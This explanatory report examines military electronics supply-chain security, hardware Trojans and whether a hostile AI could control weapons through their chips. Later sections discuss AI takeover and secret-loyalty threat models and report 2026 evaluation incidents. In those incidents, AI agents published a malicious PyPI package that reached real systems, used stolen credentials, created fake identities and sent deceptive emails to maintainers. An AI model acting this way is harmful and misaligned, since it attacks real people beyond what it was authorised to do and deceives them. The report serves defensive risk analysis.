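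The ban on circuit boards begins earlier, on January 1, 2027. It covers certain boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that carry data in weapons, command systems and other mission-critical equipment. The Pentagon has not yet proposed a rule for applying the ban, although Cohen (2026), in *The Tectonic Shift in Electronic Supply Chain Assurance*, refers to a "proposed rule." On July 2, 2026, the Pentagon issued a notice, quoted in EMSNow's *U.S. Defense Acquisition Regulation Systems Seeks Public Comment on PCBs*, requesting information to help officials write one. It took comments until August 31.

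Under the notice's waiver plan, the Pentagon would require evidence about a banned board instead of accepting the supplier's word, according to *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A contractor that wanted to use such a board would need manufacturing records, outside certification and a test at an approved assembler or a government laboratory. A Chinese board with a waiver might therefore undergo more testing than an American board without one.

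Many ordinary commercial products would be exempt, though Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) warns that the limits of the exemption are unclear. Cohen points out that the plan deals mainly with where a board was made and much less with the parts mounted on it. He runs a company that sells component inspection, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but the criticism is sound because the counterfeits that the Senate investigators traced were mostly components, not boards.

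### The July 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an order on July 20, 2026, meant to show the Pentagon who supplies its suppliers. The White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026) gives officials 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write guidance that would make contractors trace every part, material and piece of software back to its raw materials. Regulations would follow within another 90 days. Contractors would also have to vet their suppliers at every level.

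In *Peace through secure supply chains* (2026), an opinion article defending the order, White House adviser Peter Navarro argues that this is needed because a large program's supply chain may have five or six levels, while the government often sees only one or two. Tracing suppliers that far down takes a lot of work. The Pentagon began mapping the F-35's chip and engine suppliers in 2020 and later widened the effort to about 40,000 parts, Defense Daily reported.

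A complete parts list would be most useful after someone discovered a tampered chip, because officials could look up which weapons contained it. It would be less useful for detecting the tampering. The order's minimum vetting covers a supplier's finances, foreign ownership and ability to deliver, and checking these would not expose a hidden circuit. The list is also based on data from a weapon's design, development and first fielding, so it may miss parts that a depot installs decades later.

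Parts of the order apply only to metals and magnets. From January 2027, it restricts waivers that let contractors buy these materials from hostile countries. The order requires the Pentagon to review the underlying law's exemption for electronic devices but does not remove it. Most of the contractors' other duties will not begin until the Pentagon writes new rules, and the order provides no new money, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

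### What stays open

The table compares these measures with the stages of a chip's route to a weapon.

| Stage | Main protection | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Clearances at accredited design firms | A cleared designer who adds a Trojan |
| Purchased design blocks | Code review, where the vendor allows it | Blocks whose code the buyer can't see |
| Design software | General security guidance | A corrupted tool that alters an honest design |
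| Foundry | Trusted foundries; the section 5949 ban | Commercial chips from other foundries |
| Packaging and testing | Accredited plants, for custom chips | Overseas plants that handle commercial chips |
| Circuit board | The 2027 ban | Parts mounted on the board; exempt commercial products |
| Distribution | The 2012 counterfeit rules | Brokers selling discontinued parts |
| Repair | Parts lists, once the rules exist | Spares exempt from section 5949 |

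Insiders are a problem even within the trusted program. A clearance makes it less likely that an employee works for an adversary, but employees at a trusted foundry know that the chips are for the military. A saboteur at a large commercial foundry would have trouble recognizing a missile chip among thousands of other designs.

Rules about location are harder to apply to purchased design blocks and design software, because an American company can buy code from anywhere and may not know who wrote it. The Air Force has hired the research organization Battelle to work on this problem, including ways to check commercial FPGAs and purchased blocks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force taps Battelle for trusted computing solutions for COTS microelectronics*.

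Commercial parts are the largest gap. A participant at a 2016 National Academies workshop pointed out that the rule on trusted suppliers did not address them, although they made up most of the chips in mission-critical systems. The new bans cover only those that come from a banned source.

### Are trusted foundries worth the money?

Supporters can argue that the program blocks one of the most damaging attacks, in which altered masks would put a Trojan in every missile that used the chip. The change could be very small. "With one transistor, you can make something fail possibly," Navy engineer Brett Hamilton told Congress in 2015, according to Federal News Network. Trusted foundries also accept small military orders that a commercial factory might refuse. Older technology is often good enough, since a weapon in service for 40 years needs a steady supply of the same chip more than it needs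 the newest one.

The GlobalFoundries contract also costs much less than building and running an advanced factory. It averages at most $310 million a year, whereas Mak told Congress that such a factory cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run.

Critics say the Pentagon gets worse chips in exchange for security. The National Academies wrote that the trusted sites were "far behind the leading edge" and that the program's best technology around 2018 was 90 nanometers. The trade press reported more advanced technology, 32 nanometers in 2017 and 14 in 2018, so the 90-nanometer figure may apply only to one type of accreditation. But even 14 nanometers was a generation or more behind the best commercial factories. The Pentagon's standard for leading-edge chips has also become stricter. In 2015 GAO counted anything at 90 nanometers or below as leading-edge,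 whereas a later paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) put the line at 7.

The rules can also cause delays. Engineers quickly designed a chip to help GPS receivers resist jamming, but the Air Force then spent years overcoming regulatory barriers to making it in American facilities, according to the National Academies. During those years, an enemy could jam the older receivers, which takes far less effort than planting a Trojan.

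New factories would not solve all of this. The National Academies thought the Pentagon would struggle to design competitive chips for the most advanced processes even if manufacturing were free, because a commercial design can cost up to $1 billion and the military buys too few chips to spread that cost.

The trusted foundry program is easiest to justify for chips whose designs are secret or whose failure would disable a whole class of weapons. For other chips, the Pentagon would probably gain more safety by spending the money on checking commercial parts, since an attacker who can't get into a trusted foundry can still try to sell a compromised memory chip to a depot.

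## How much of a force could one backdoor reach?

A single backdoor could probably reach only a small part of a large military, because weapons use such different parts and software. The main exceptions are parts that many weapons share, such as navigation receivers and data links, and large fleets of one type, such as the F-35 fighter. This variety protects much better against an attacker who wants to control weapons than against one who only wants to disable them.

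### The argument from variety

Partial counts give a sense of how many kinds of weapon the United States has. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, from submarines to hypersonic missiles, but only ones that the Pentagon is developing, buying or planning. According to GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024), about 700 types of weapon system will need a new satellite navigation receiver. The Defense Logistics Agency supported more than 2,250 weapon systems, according to its *DLA at a Glance* (around 2013). The agency manages over 5 million items, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2025), but these include food, clothing and medical supplies as well as spare parts.

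These counts use different definitions, and one name can cover several versions of a weapon. The F-35, for example, comes in three variants. According to officials cited in GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the aircraft now in service also have multiple configurations, which need different parts and maintenance.

Weapons use many different chips, which limits how many contain the altered one. The most widely used chip that GAO's undercover buyers ordered in 2012 was in at least 63 weapon systems, about 3 percent of the 2,250 that the Defense Logistics Agency supported at the time, though the two agencies may not count systems in the same way. Weapons of different ages contain different generations of chips, and allies often buy from their own suppliers.

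Variety also limits what a payload can do. If a missile's steering computer and a ship's radar contain the same processor, a payload that stops the processor would damage both, but one that steers the missile left would do nothing useful in the radar. An attacker who wants to direct weapons therefore needs a separate payload for each type.

### Where weapons share parts

The new GPS receivers are the best documented example of a shared part. They pick up M-code, an encrypted military signal that is harder to jam or imitate than older GPS signals. Each receiver contains a custom chip made only by GlobalFoundries. According to GAO, the Pentagon placed bulk orders in 2021 and 2022 as part of a plan to buy nearly 1 million of these chips, enough to last until about 2030. They will go into aircraft, ships, ground vehicles, munitions and handheld devices. Each will be connected to an antenna, through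 which an attacker might be able to send it a command.

A backdoor in one of these chips would still not reach all 700 types of weapon. Raytheon and BAE Systems each ordered their own chips, so a Trojan in one company's design would not be in the other's. The Pentagon is also introducing the receivers gradually, and chose just over 50 systems to get them first. In 2021 GAO noted that some weapons had complex and unique needs, which would make it harder for an attacker to predict what a payload would do in each. But many of the circuit cards that carry the chips use much of the same software, so a payload that affected only the card might work in many weapons.

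Buying so many chips at once also helps the defender. A thorough inspection of one chip could expose a Trojan in the foundry's masks, and the Pentagon has years of stock to choose from.

Data links are another shared part. Link 16 is an encrypted radio network through which aircraft, ships and ground units exchange positions and targets. Many of these units connect through a family of terminals called MIDS. By February 2020 the program had delivered more than 10,500 of the older model and ordered 4,823 of a newer one, according to the Department of Defense's *MIDS December 2019 SAR*. The newer terminals are in more than 45 American and foreign types of platform, according to a manufacturer's statement in European Security & Defence (2026).

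However, several companies make the terminals. In 2012 the Department of Defense was buying them from two competing American suppliers, Data Link Solutions and ViaSat, while EuroMIDS in Paris supplied European countries. Their terminals have to exchange the same messages but can contain different circuits. Encryption may be a more widely shared weakness, because the NSA required an upgrade across the program by January 2022. Such an upgrade could remove an old backdoor or introduce a new one into several companies' terminals.

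The F-35 is reducing the variety of aircraft in service by replacing the F-16 and older Harriers and Hornets. American forces have more than 800 F-35s and plan to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s. Lockheed Martin has delivered more than 1,335 worldwide, and 20 countries take part in the program, according to its *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026). These countries share most sources of spare parts, so a bad batch could end up in several air forces. An attacker who worked out how to direct one F-35 might be able to reuse much of the payload on hundreds of others.

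Most of the programs in GAO's 2026 assessment use or plan to use a modular open systems approach. This means building weapons with standard connections, so that one company's radio or computer can replace another's. The same module could then appear in a tank and a helicopter, and standard data formats would save an attacker some of the work of studying each. But standard connections also let the owner replace a suspect module quickly or buy modules from several companies.

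Cheap drones from different manufacturers can share parts, because small firms often buy the same commercial flight controllers, radios and cameras. Counting drone models would then overstate the variety, just as counting brands would have hidden the ZBT firmware that researchers found in 20 router models. But armies lose and replace cheap drones quickly, so few of the altered ones may be left if an attacker waits years to use a backdoor.

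### The software monoculture debate

Security experts have argued about the danger of sharing one system since at least 2003, when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* that nearly all personal computers had the same weaknesses because they ran Microsoft Windows. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. They argued that backup computers protect against random faults but not against an attack that also works on the backups. The trade association that published the report had already criticized Microsoft during the government's antitrust case against the company.

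Their greatest fear was a cascade, in which each infected computer attacks others. A hardware Trojan can't spread this way, because a missile with an altered chip can't put that chip into another missile. The attacker has to plant every copy in advance and get an order to each one. But the warning about backups still applies to hardware, since a spare radar with the same altered chip may fail along with the first.

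In *Monoculture*, Geer and Aucsmith (2003) debated what to do about the problem. Geer wanted a greater variety of systems. Aucsmith replied that variety costs money, and that airlines standardize their aircraft even though a design defect could ground a whole fleet. Armed forces have the same reason to standardize, because each extra type of aircraft needs its own spares and training.

Different types of aircraft can share a risk when they use parts from the same company. In July 2022 the US military grounded aircraft because of suspect explosive cartridges in ejection seats made by Martin-Baker. The groundings included F-35s, F/A-18 Hornets, EA-18G Growlers and several types of trainer, according to *F-35 Ejection Seat Problem Was Discovered 3 Months Ago* (2022). Rich (2022) reported that the Air Force thought the problem might affect 40 percent of its T-38 trainers and 15 percent of its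 T-6s. But Martin-Baker said the defect was unique to the F-35, according to a second report by Rich.

The trainers began flying again a day after the Air Force grounded them, as each one passed inspection. A suspected Trojan would be harder to rule out, because the most reliable inspection destroys the chip. An attacker might therefore ground more aircraft by letting the owner discover one backdoor than by activating it.

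Schneier signed the 2003 warning but later found three flaws in it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he pointed out that computers running the same software still have different settings and defenses. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Differences in weapons' software and connections may also block an order to a backdoor, but an owner can't update a chip's circuit the way computer users update antivirus software.

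Schneier also argued that one system guarded by experts can be safer than two that nobody understands well. The M-code chip is a good candidate for this because the Pentagon can focus its inspections on a few designs from one foundry.

His third objection was that two varieties are little better than one, and that a mixed network gives attackers more weak points to choose from. The first part is less convincing for hardware. An attacker can start writing code for a second operating system today, but to subvert a second company's chip, they have to get into that company before it makes the chip. Whether the second part holds depends on the attacker's goal, because more suppliers mean more chances to sabotage one weapon, but each backdoor then reaches fewer weapons.

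### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a force has 10,000 weapons, 50 each of 200 types, and an attacker has planted a Trojan in one model of chip. The table shows how many weapons the attacker could disable with one signal.

| Condition | Assumption | Types left | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon uses this model of chip | A quarter of all types | 50 | 2,500 |
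| A signal can reach the chip | 40 percent of those types | 20 | 1,000 |
| The weapon can't work without the chip | 80 percent of those types | 16 | 800 |
| The weapon contains an altered copy | 60 percent of the weapons in each type | 16 | 480 |
| The weapon is on when the signal arrives | Half of those weapons | 16 | 240 |

The attacker can disable 240 weapons, or 2.4 percent of the force. To direct weapons rather than disable them, the attacker needs a separate payload for each type, and has written one for only two of the 16 types. Those two types include 100 weapons, of which 30 meet the last two conditions, or 0.3 percent of the force. Even that is a high estimate, because directing a weapon usually requires staying in contact with it.

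The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Weapons disabled | Weapons directed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 30 |
| Half of all types use the chip | 480 | 30 |
| A signal can reach the chip in every type that uses it | 600 | 30 |
| Every copy of the chip is altered | 400 | 50 |
| The attacker has payloads for directing ten types | 240 | 150 |
| One of the two types the attacker can direct has 2,040 weapons, and every other type in the force has 40 | 792 | 624 |

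Using the chip in more types of weapon helps an attacker disable more weapons, but it doesn't help the attacker direct more of them without writing more payloads. Fleet size matters most for directing weapons. If a fifth of the force's weapons are of one type that the attacker understands, the number the attacker can direct rises from 30 to 624 with no extra payload.

The calculation treats the conditions as independent, but an attacker would look for a chip that meets several of them at once, such as a navigation chip, which is widely used and connected to an antenna. However, some weapons will already be out of action, for example because they are waiting for spare parts, and disabling those gains an attacker little. In fiscal year 2025, American F-35s were able to perform at least one of their missions only 44 percent of the time, according to GAO.

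### Could an attacker target a shared function instead?

An attacker may not need to reach many weapons if they all depend on the same communications or navigation. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, although an accident, shows how this can happen. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but the disruption was wide because many critical services used CrowdStrike. The Wilson Center reported that those affected included banks, airlines and hospitals. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* argued that a whole system can fail when any one of the companies behind it does.

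Suppose 60 types of weapon in the invented force use the same navigation chip, and a signal can reach it in all of them. With the same shares altered and switched on, 900 weapons would lose satellite navigation at once. Variety among the weapons would do little to prevent this. Many of the 900 would still work, because some receivers also contain inertial navigation, which estimates position from the weapon's own movements, but they would become less accurate over time.

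Ships and aircraft that lost Link 16 could still fire, but they would have to rely more on their own sensors and on voice radio. This could be disastrous during a large missile attack, when ships need to share radar data quickly, but much less serious on an ordinary patrol. The best protection is a second way to communicate or navigate that doesn't use the same chips, because a backup with the same backdoor could fail too.

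Shared functions also make it easier to send different types of weapons off course. A navigation receiver reports a position whether it is in a ship or a missile, so a payload that shifted the position by 300 meters might affect several types without the attacker having to study each weapon's steering system. However, inertial navigation could expose a sudden jump in position, and the attacker could not choose where a missile landed without knowing where its owner had aimed it.

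An attacker who put false targets on a data link could also lead a crew to fire at the wrong thing, which would come closer to directing the weapon. The attacker would have to get past the link's encryption and make the false targets match what the crew saw on its own radar.

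## Could a hostile AI gain control of weapons through their hardware?

A hostile AI could in principle exploit weapons hardware in the same ways as a hostile state, but there is no confirmed case of one trying. It would have a better chance of disabling some weapons at a chosen moment than of commanding them, and either would often be easier to do through software. It would face the same obstacles in reaching a chip whether it was hostile because it had developed its own aims or because someone had secretly trained it to serve theirs.

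### Three routes to a weapon's chips

An AI could use flaws that chips already contain, plant new ones during design work, or get people to tamper with parts.

| Route | Access the AI needs | Delay before it affects a weapon | Where people could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing flaws | Details or samples of the chip, and a way to reach it inside the weapon | No manufacturing delay, only the time to find the flaw and get in | Laboratory work on samples; a break-in at a depot or contractor |
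| Design work | Permission to edit the chip's code or run the design software | About half a year for some spare parts, years for a new weapon | Code review, records of the AI's work, tests of the chip |
| People and companies | Money, communications, and helpers who are willing or deceived | Little more than shipping time for a part that already exists, years for an operation like Mossad's | Helpers who refuse or report it; payments; inspections |

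An AI would need the least preparation to exploit an existing flaw, because the manufacturer has already built it into finished chips, as Actel did with the ProASIC3's test key. Finding such flaws involves a lot of reading, such as studying that chip's programming scripts, and an AI could do this faster than people. But finding the key also took physical measurements, so an AI would need a laboratory and probably people to work in it. It would then need a way into the weapon, such as a depot computer that technicians connect to the weapon.

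An AI that helps design chips would already have access to the code, which is the hardest part of inserting a Trojan. Experiments have shown that language models can write working Trojans for small circuits. One AI model could also work for both Raytheon and BAE Systems, whereas a corrupt engineer at Raytheon can't alter a BAE Systems chip. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar point about the AI systems inside weapons, warning that separate suppliers could share a single point of failure if they all relied on AI from one developer. Buying chips from two companies would then give less protection than it seems to. However, a reviewer who caught the AI at one company could warn the others to search for the same change.

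How long a hardware Trojan takes to enter service depends on what the chip is for. An emulated replacement for a discontinued chip takes about half a year on average, and a redesigned board about a year. New weapons take much longer, because engineers choose the chips early in development. The Pentagon has also bought enough military GPS chips to last until about 2030, so a Trojan in a later design might not enter service until after that.

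An AI that worked through people would not have to tell them the truth. Mossad's saleswoman reportedly did not know what was in her pagers, and GAO's investigators bought parts through a fictitious company. But somebody would still have to make the altered part, pay for it, ship it and install it. An engineer whom the AI asked to change a circuit would have something to report, even if the broker who sold the chip thought it was ordinary.

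### What the AI-risk authors argue

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the broadest case for concern in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities worked together to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they might want to. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves.

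In scenarios that Karnofsky calls speculative examples of what might happen, the AI copies could earn money, recruit human allies and find somewhere to operate that people could not easily shut down. They would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning. He imagines them breaking into so many computer systems that they could "disable or control most others' equipment". A dormant circuit would suit a strategy of waiting, but he does not discuss altered chips. He comes closest when he suggests that AIs might work with people, some of them unaware of the plan, to manufacture robots with backdoors, though these would be new machines rather than the missiles and radars that armies already own.

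Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize a country. In one of their scenarios, the head of an AI company has its systems secretly trained to be loyal to him. Those systems help build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until the armed forces deploy AI that will carry out a coup on his orders. They also warn that an AI with a secret loyalty could leave backdoors or subtle bugs in the military systems it designs. If inspectors examined the weapons more closely than they examined the AI that designed them, a bug might be easier to hide than a secret loyalty in the weapon itself.

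They do not say whether such a backdoor would be in software or hardware. They describe chips only as computing power that a company can buy or design for itself, never as parts that someone has tampered with. They cite the Defense Science Board's 2017 supply chain study only as background on the military's exposure to cyberattack.

Davidson and colleagues also distinguish a secret loyalty from a Trojan. A secretly loyal AI would adapt to circumstances and keep working toward its master's goals, whereas a Trojan, as they use the term, is a change that makes an AI misbehave in response to a few rare inputs. A hardware Trojan is similarly limited, since its designer has to choose most of its effects in advance. Putting one in an autonomous weapon could remove much of that limitation. Because the weapon already navigates and chooses targets itself, the Trojan might only have to make it accept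 orders from an outsider, who could choose the target later.

The danger of a hostile AI gaining control of weapons through their hardware lies mostly in the future. According to the paper, today's military systems are neither autonomous nor common enough for hacking them to make a coup possible.

A coup by a person might also end with an AI in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone using AI to seize power would have to trust it so much that a disloyal system could easily take over. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed only until the AI seized power for itself.

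### What AI agents did to software supply chains in 2026

None of these authors had an example of an AI attacking a supply chain without being asked to. Several appeared in 2026, all during tests and all involving software.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a test in which its Mythos 5 model had to break into a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install. The package ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's network.

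Early in the test, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations in separate incidents. The two organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

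The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar problem between July 25 and 28. In 10 of the 122 attempts it ran at two hacking challenges, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the volunteers who maintain shared software.

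In a technical paper that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the institute reported that all of these attempts had failed and that it knew of no real harm. The institute also wrote that it was unclear how far the model had understood that the people were real. OpenAI said the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally restrict hacking. The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks.

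On September 28, AISI published test results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In the tests, which were entirely simulated, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Astra did better in a different simulation, where it received 34 flags for serious misconduct across 54,218 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two simulations measured different things, so an AI could behave better in everyday work and worse in a hacking test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may not be reliable in every setting even if no failures have been observed.

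#### What carries over to hardware

These incidents show that an AI agent may attack a supplier when its task is to attack someone else, and that the victims may not notice. An agent that designs chips could take a similar shortcut. But these methods work much better in software. A package can reach its victims within minutes of publication, whereas somebody has to manufacture a chip and fit it to a weapon. An agent can also see at once whether its code has run and try again if it fails, while the author of a hardware Trojan has to commit to one design and may wait years to learn whether it works.

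The PyPI incident also shows how hard it is to aim such an attack. The model targeted an invented company but reached 15 real systems it had no information about. Anyone who puts altered chips on the commercial market has the same difficulty controlling where they end up.

Hardware does give the attacker one advantage, because nobody can delete a circuit from a missile the way PyPI could delete the package within an hour.

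### The case against worrying about chips

A skeptic can accept everything Karnofsky says about the danger of AI and still doubt that chips would contribute much to it. An AI planning to attack next year could not rely on a chip that will enter service in 2032. If it could wait, it would have to predict which weapons would matter by then, what software they would run, and whether a depot would replace the chip before the attack.

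AI developers also replace their models much faster than armed forces replace chips. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and OpenAI published its description of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The AI that planted a Trojan would probably be out of use long before the weapon was ready. A later model would need the same aims and the trigger, so the first would have to leave a record, which investigators might also find. The chain of secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe could solve this problem, but only if every generation of models passed the secret on undetected.

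Another limitation is that a single backdoor may reach few weapons. In the hypothetical force of 10,000 weapons, one backdoor disabled 240 and directed 30. An AI working at several chip companies could reach more, but it would still need a separate payload for most types of weapon it wanted to direct.

Attacking software also usually takes fewer resources than attacking hardware. Anyone who controls a weapon's update system or the computer that loads its mission data can change the weapon's behavior without altering a chip, and can adjust the attack if the weapon's software changes. An AI with enough access to subvert a chip design might well have access to some of that software too.

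The strongest argument for taking this threat seriously is that altered chips would survive a cleanup. If people discovered a hostile AI in their networks, they would probably wipe the computers and reinstall software from clean copies. A Trojan in the silicon would remain, which could make it a useful backup for an AI planning far ahead. The delay might also shrink. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to speed up military research enormously, and eventually to design and manufacture weapons without human workers. That would remove many of the people who might otherwise notice tampering. But an AI in charge of a weapons factory could build weapons that obeyed it, so it would have little need to hide a circuit in someone else's.

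### Do many conditions make success unlikely?

To control weapons through hardware planted in advance, an AI would have to insert the hardware, get it past testing, have it end up in the right weapons, be able to send it an order, and give it a useful payload. Multiplying the chances of each can give a tiny number, but the usual objection is that the conditions are not independent, because an AI able to meet one would probably be good at meeting the others.

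An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the hostile AI is highly capable and trusted by many companies. If it is, it has an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition. Otherwise, it has a 10 percent chance of meeting each one.

| | Chance of meeting each condition | Chance of meeting all five |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, trusted AI | 80% | 33% |
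| Weaker or closely supervised AI | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average, if the conditions were independent | 17% | 0.014% |
| Average, with the correlation included | 17% | 3.3% |

Someone who knew only the 17 percent average and multiplied five such chances together would put the chance of success at about 1 in 7,000. The correct answer in this example is about 1 in 30, roughly 230 times higher. Nearly all of the risk comes from the capable, trusted AI, so the risk depends more on how likely such an AI is to exist than on how many obstacles there are.

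But some of the conditions conflict. A longer trigger is harder to find but harder to deliver, and a circuit small enough to hide has little room for the logic needed to direct anything. Even a clever designer has to make these compromises, so a very capable AI might still not have an 80 percent chance of meeting every condition.

An attacker also doesn't have to succeed at every attempt. If an AI tried ten independent plans, each with a 3 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 26 percent. This assumes that a failed plan does no harm to the others. If each attempt also carried a 10 percent chance of discovery, the AI would have about a 65 percent chance of being exposed by the tenth. One discovery could lead the owner to search for the rest. Israel faced this risk once Hezbollah's pagers had exploded, and had to detonate the group's radios too.

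An attacker would also choose the easiest plan available, and for weapons that is often not a hardware Trojan. The reply is a good reason to think that a capable AI might find some way to interfere with weapons, but a weaker reason to expect it to do so through chips, because easier routes make a chip Trojan less necessary. The most likely hardware route would probably be existing flaws, which an AI could look for in many chips at once without planting anything.

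### Would an AI rather disable weapons or command them?

An AI without forces of its own would gain much less from disabling an enemy's missiles than a state that could follow up with its army. Karnofsky notes that people could respond to a hostile AI by attacking or shutting down the places where most of its servers were. Disabling missiles might delay an attack on a remote or defended site, but it would not stop technicians from cutting the power to an ordinary data center. The AI would also lose its advantage once engineers found the fault or replaced the parts.

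Disabling weapons would be more useful to an AI that already had people or machines fighting for it. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which an attacker disables some military systems and takes control of others. They point out that small groups have seized power when nobody intervened, as 10 soldiers did in Ghana in 1981. If a few loyal units were enough to seize a capital, a backdoor that kept other units out of action for one day could decide the outcome, even if it reached only a small share of the country's weapons. But those coups succeeded partly because other soldiers chose not to fight, and soldiers whose vehicles were disabled could still resist on foot.

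Commanding weapons would give the AI force of its own, but with most of today's weapons that force would not last long. A missile can be used only once. An aircraft or a drone needs people to refuel, rearm and repair it, and they would stop as soon as they realized they no longer controlled it. An AI could use hijacked weapons to threaten people into cooperating, though it would have to make the threat believable without using up the few weapons it controlled. Command becomes much more valuable if robots also do the refueling and repairs.

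Some protections against a disloyal AI could make weapons easier for an attacker to disable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the weapon's neural network. This would let commanders stop weapons that turned against them, but it would also put a remote kill switch in every weapon. An attacker who stole the codes or found a flaw in the switch could disable weapons without having to plant anything in them. Giving each weapon its own code would limit the damage, as separate keys would have done for the ProASIC3.
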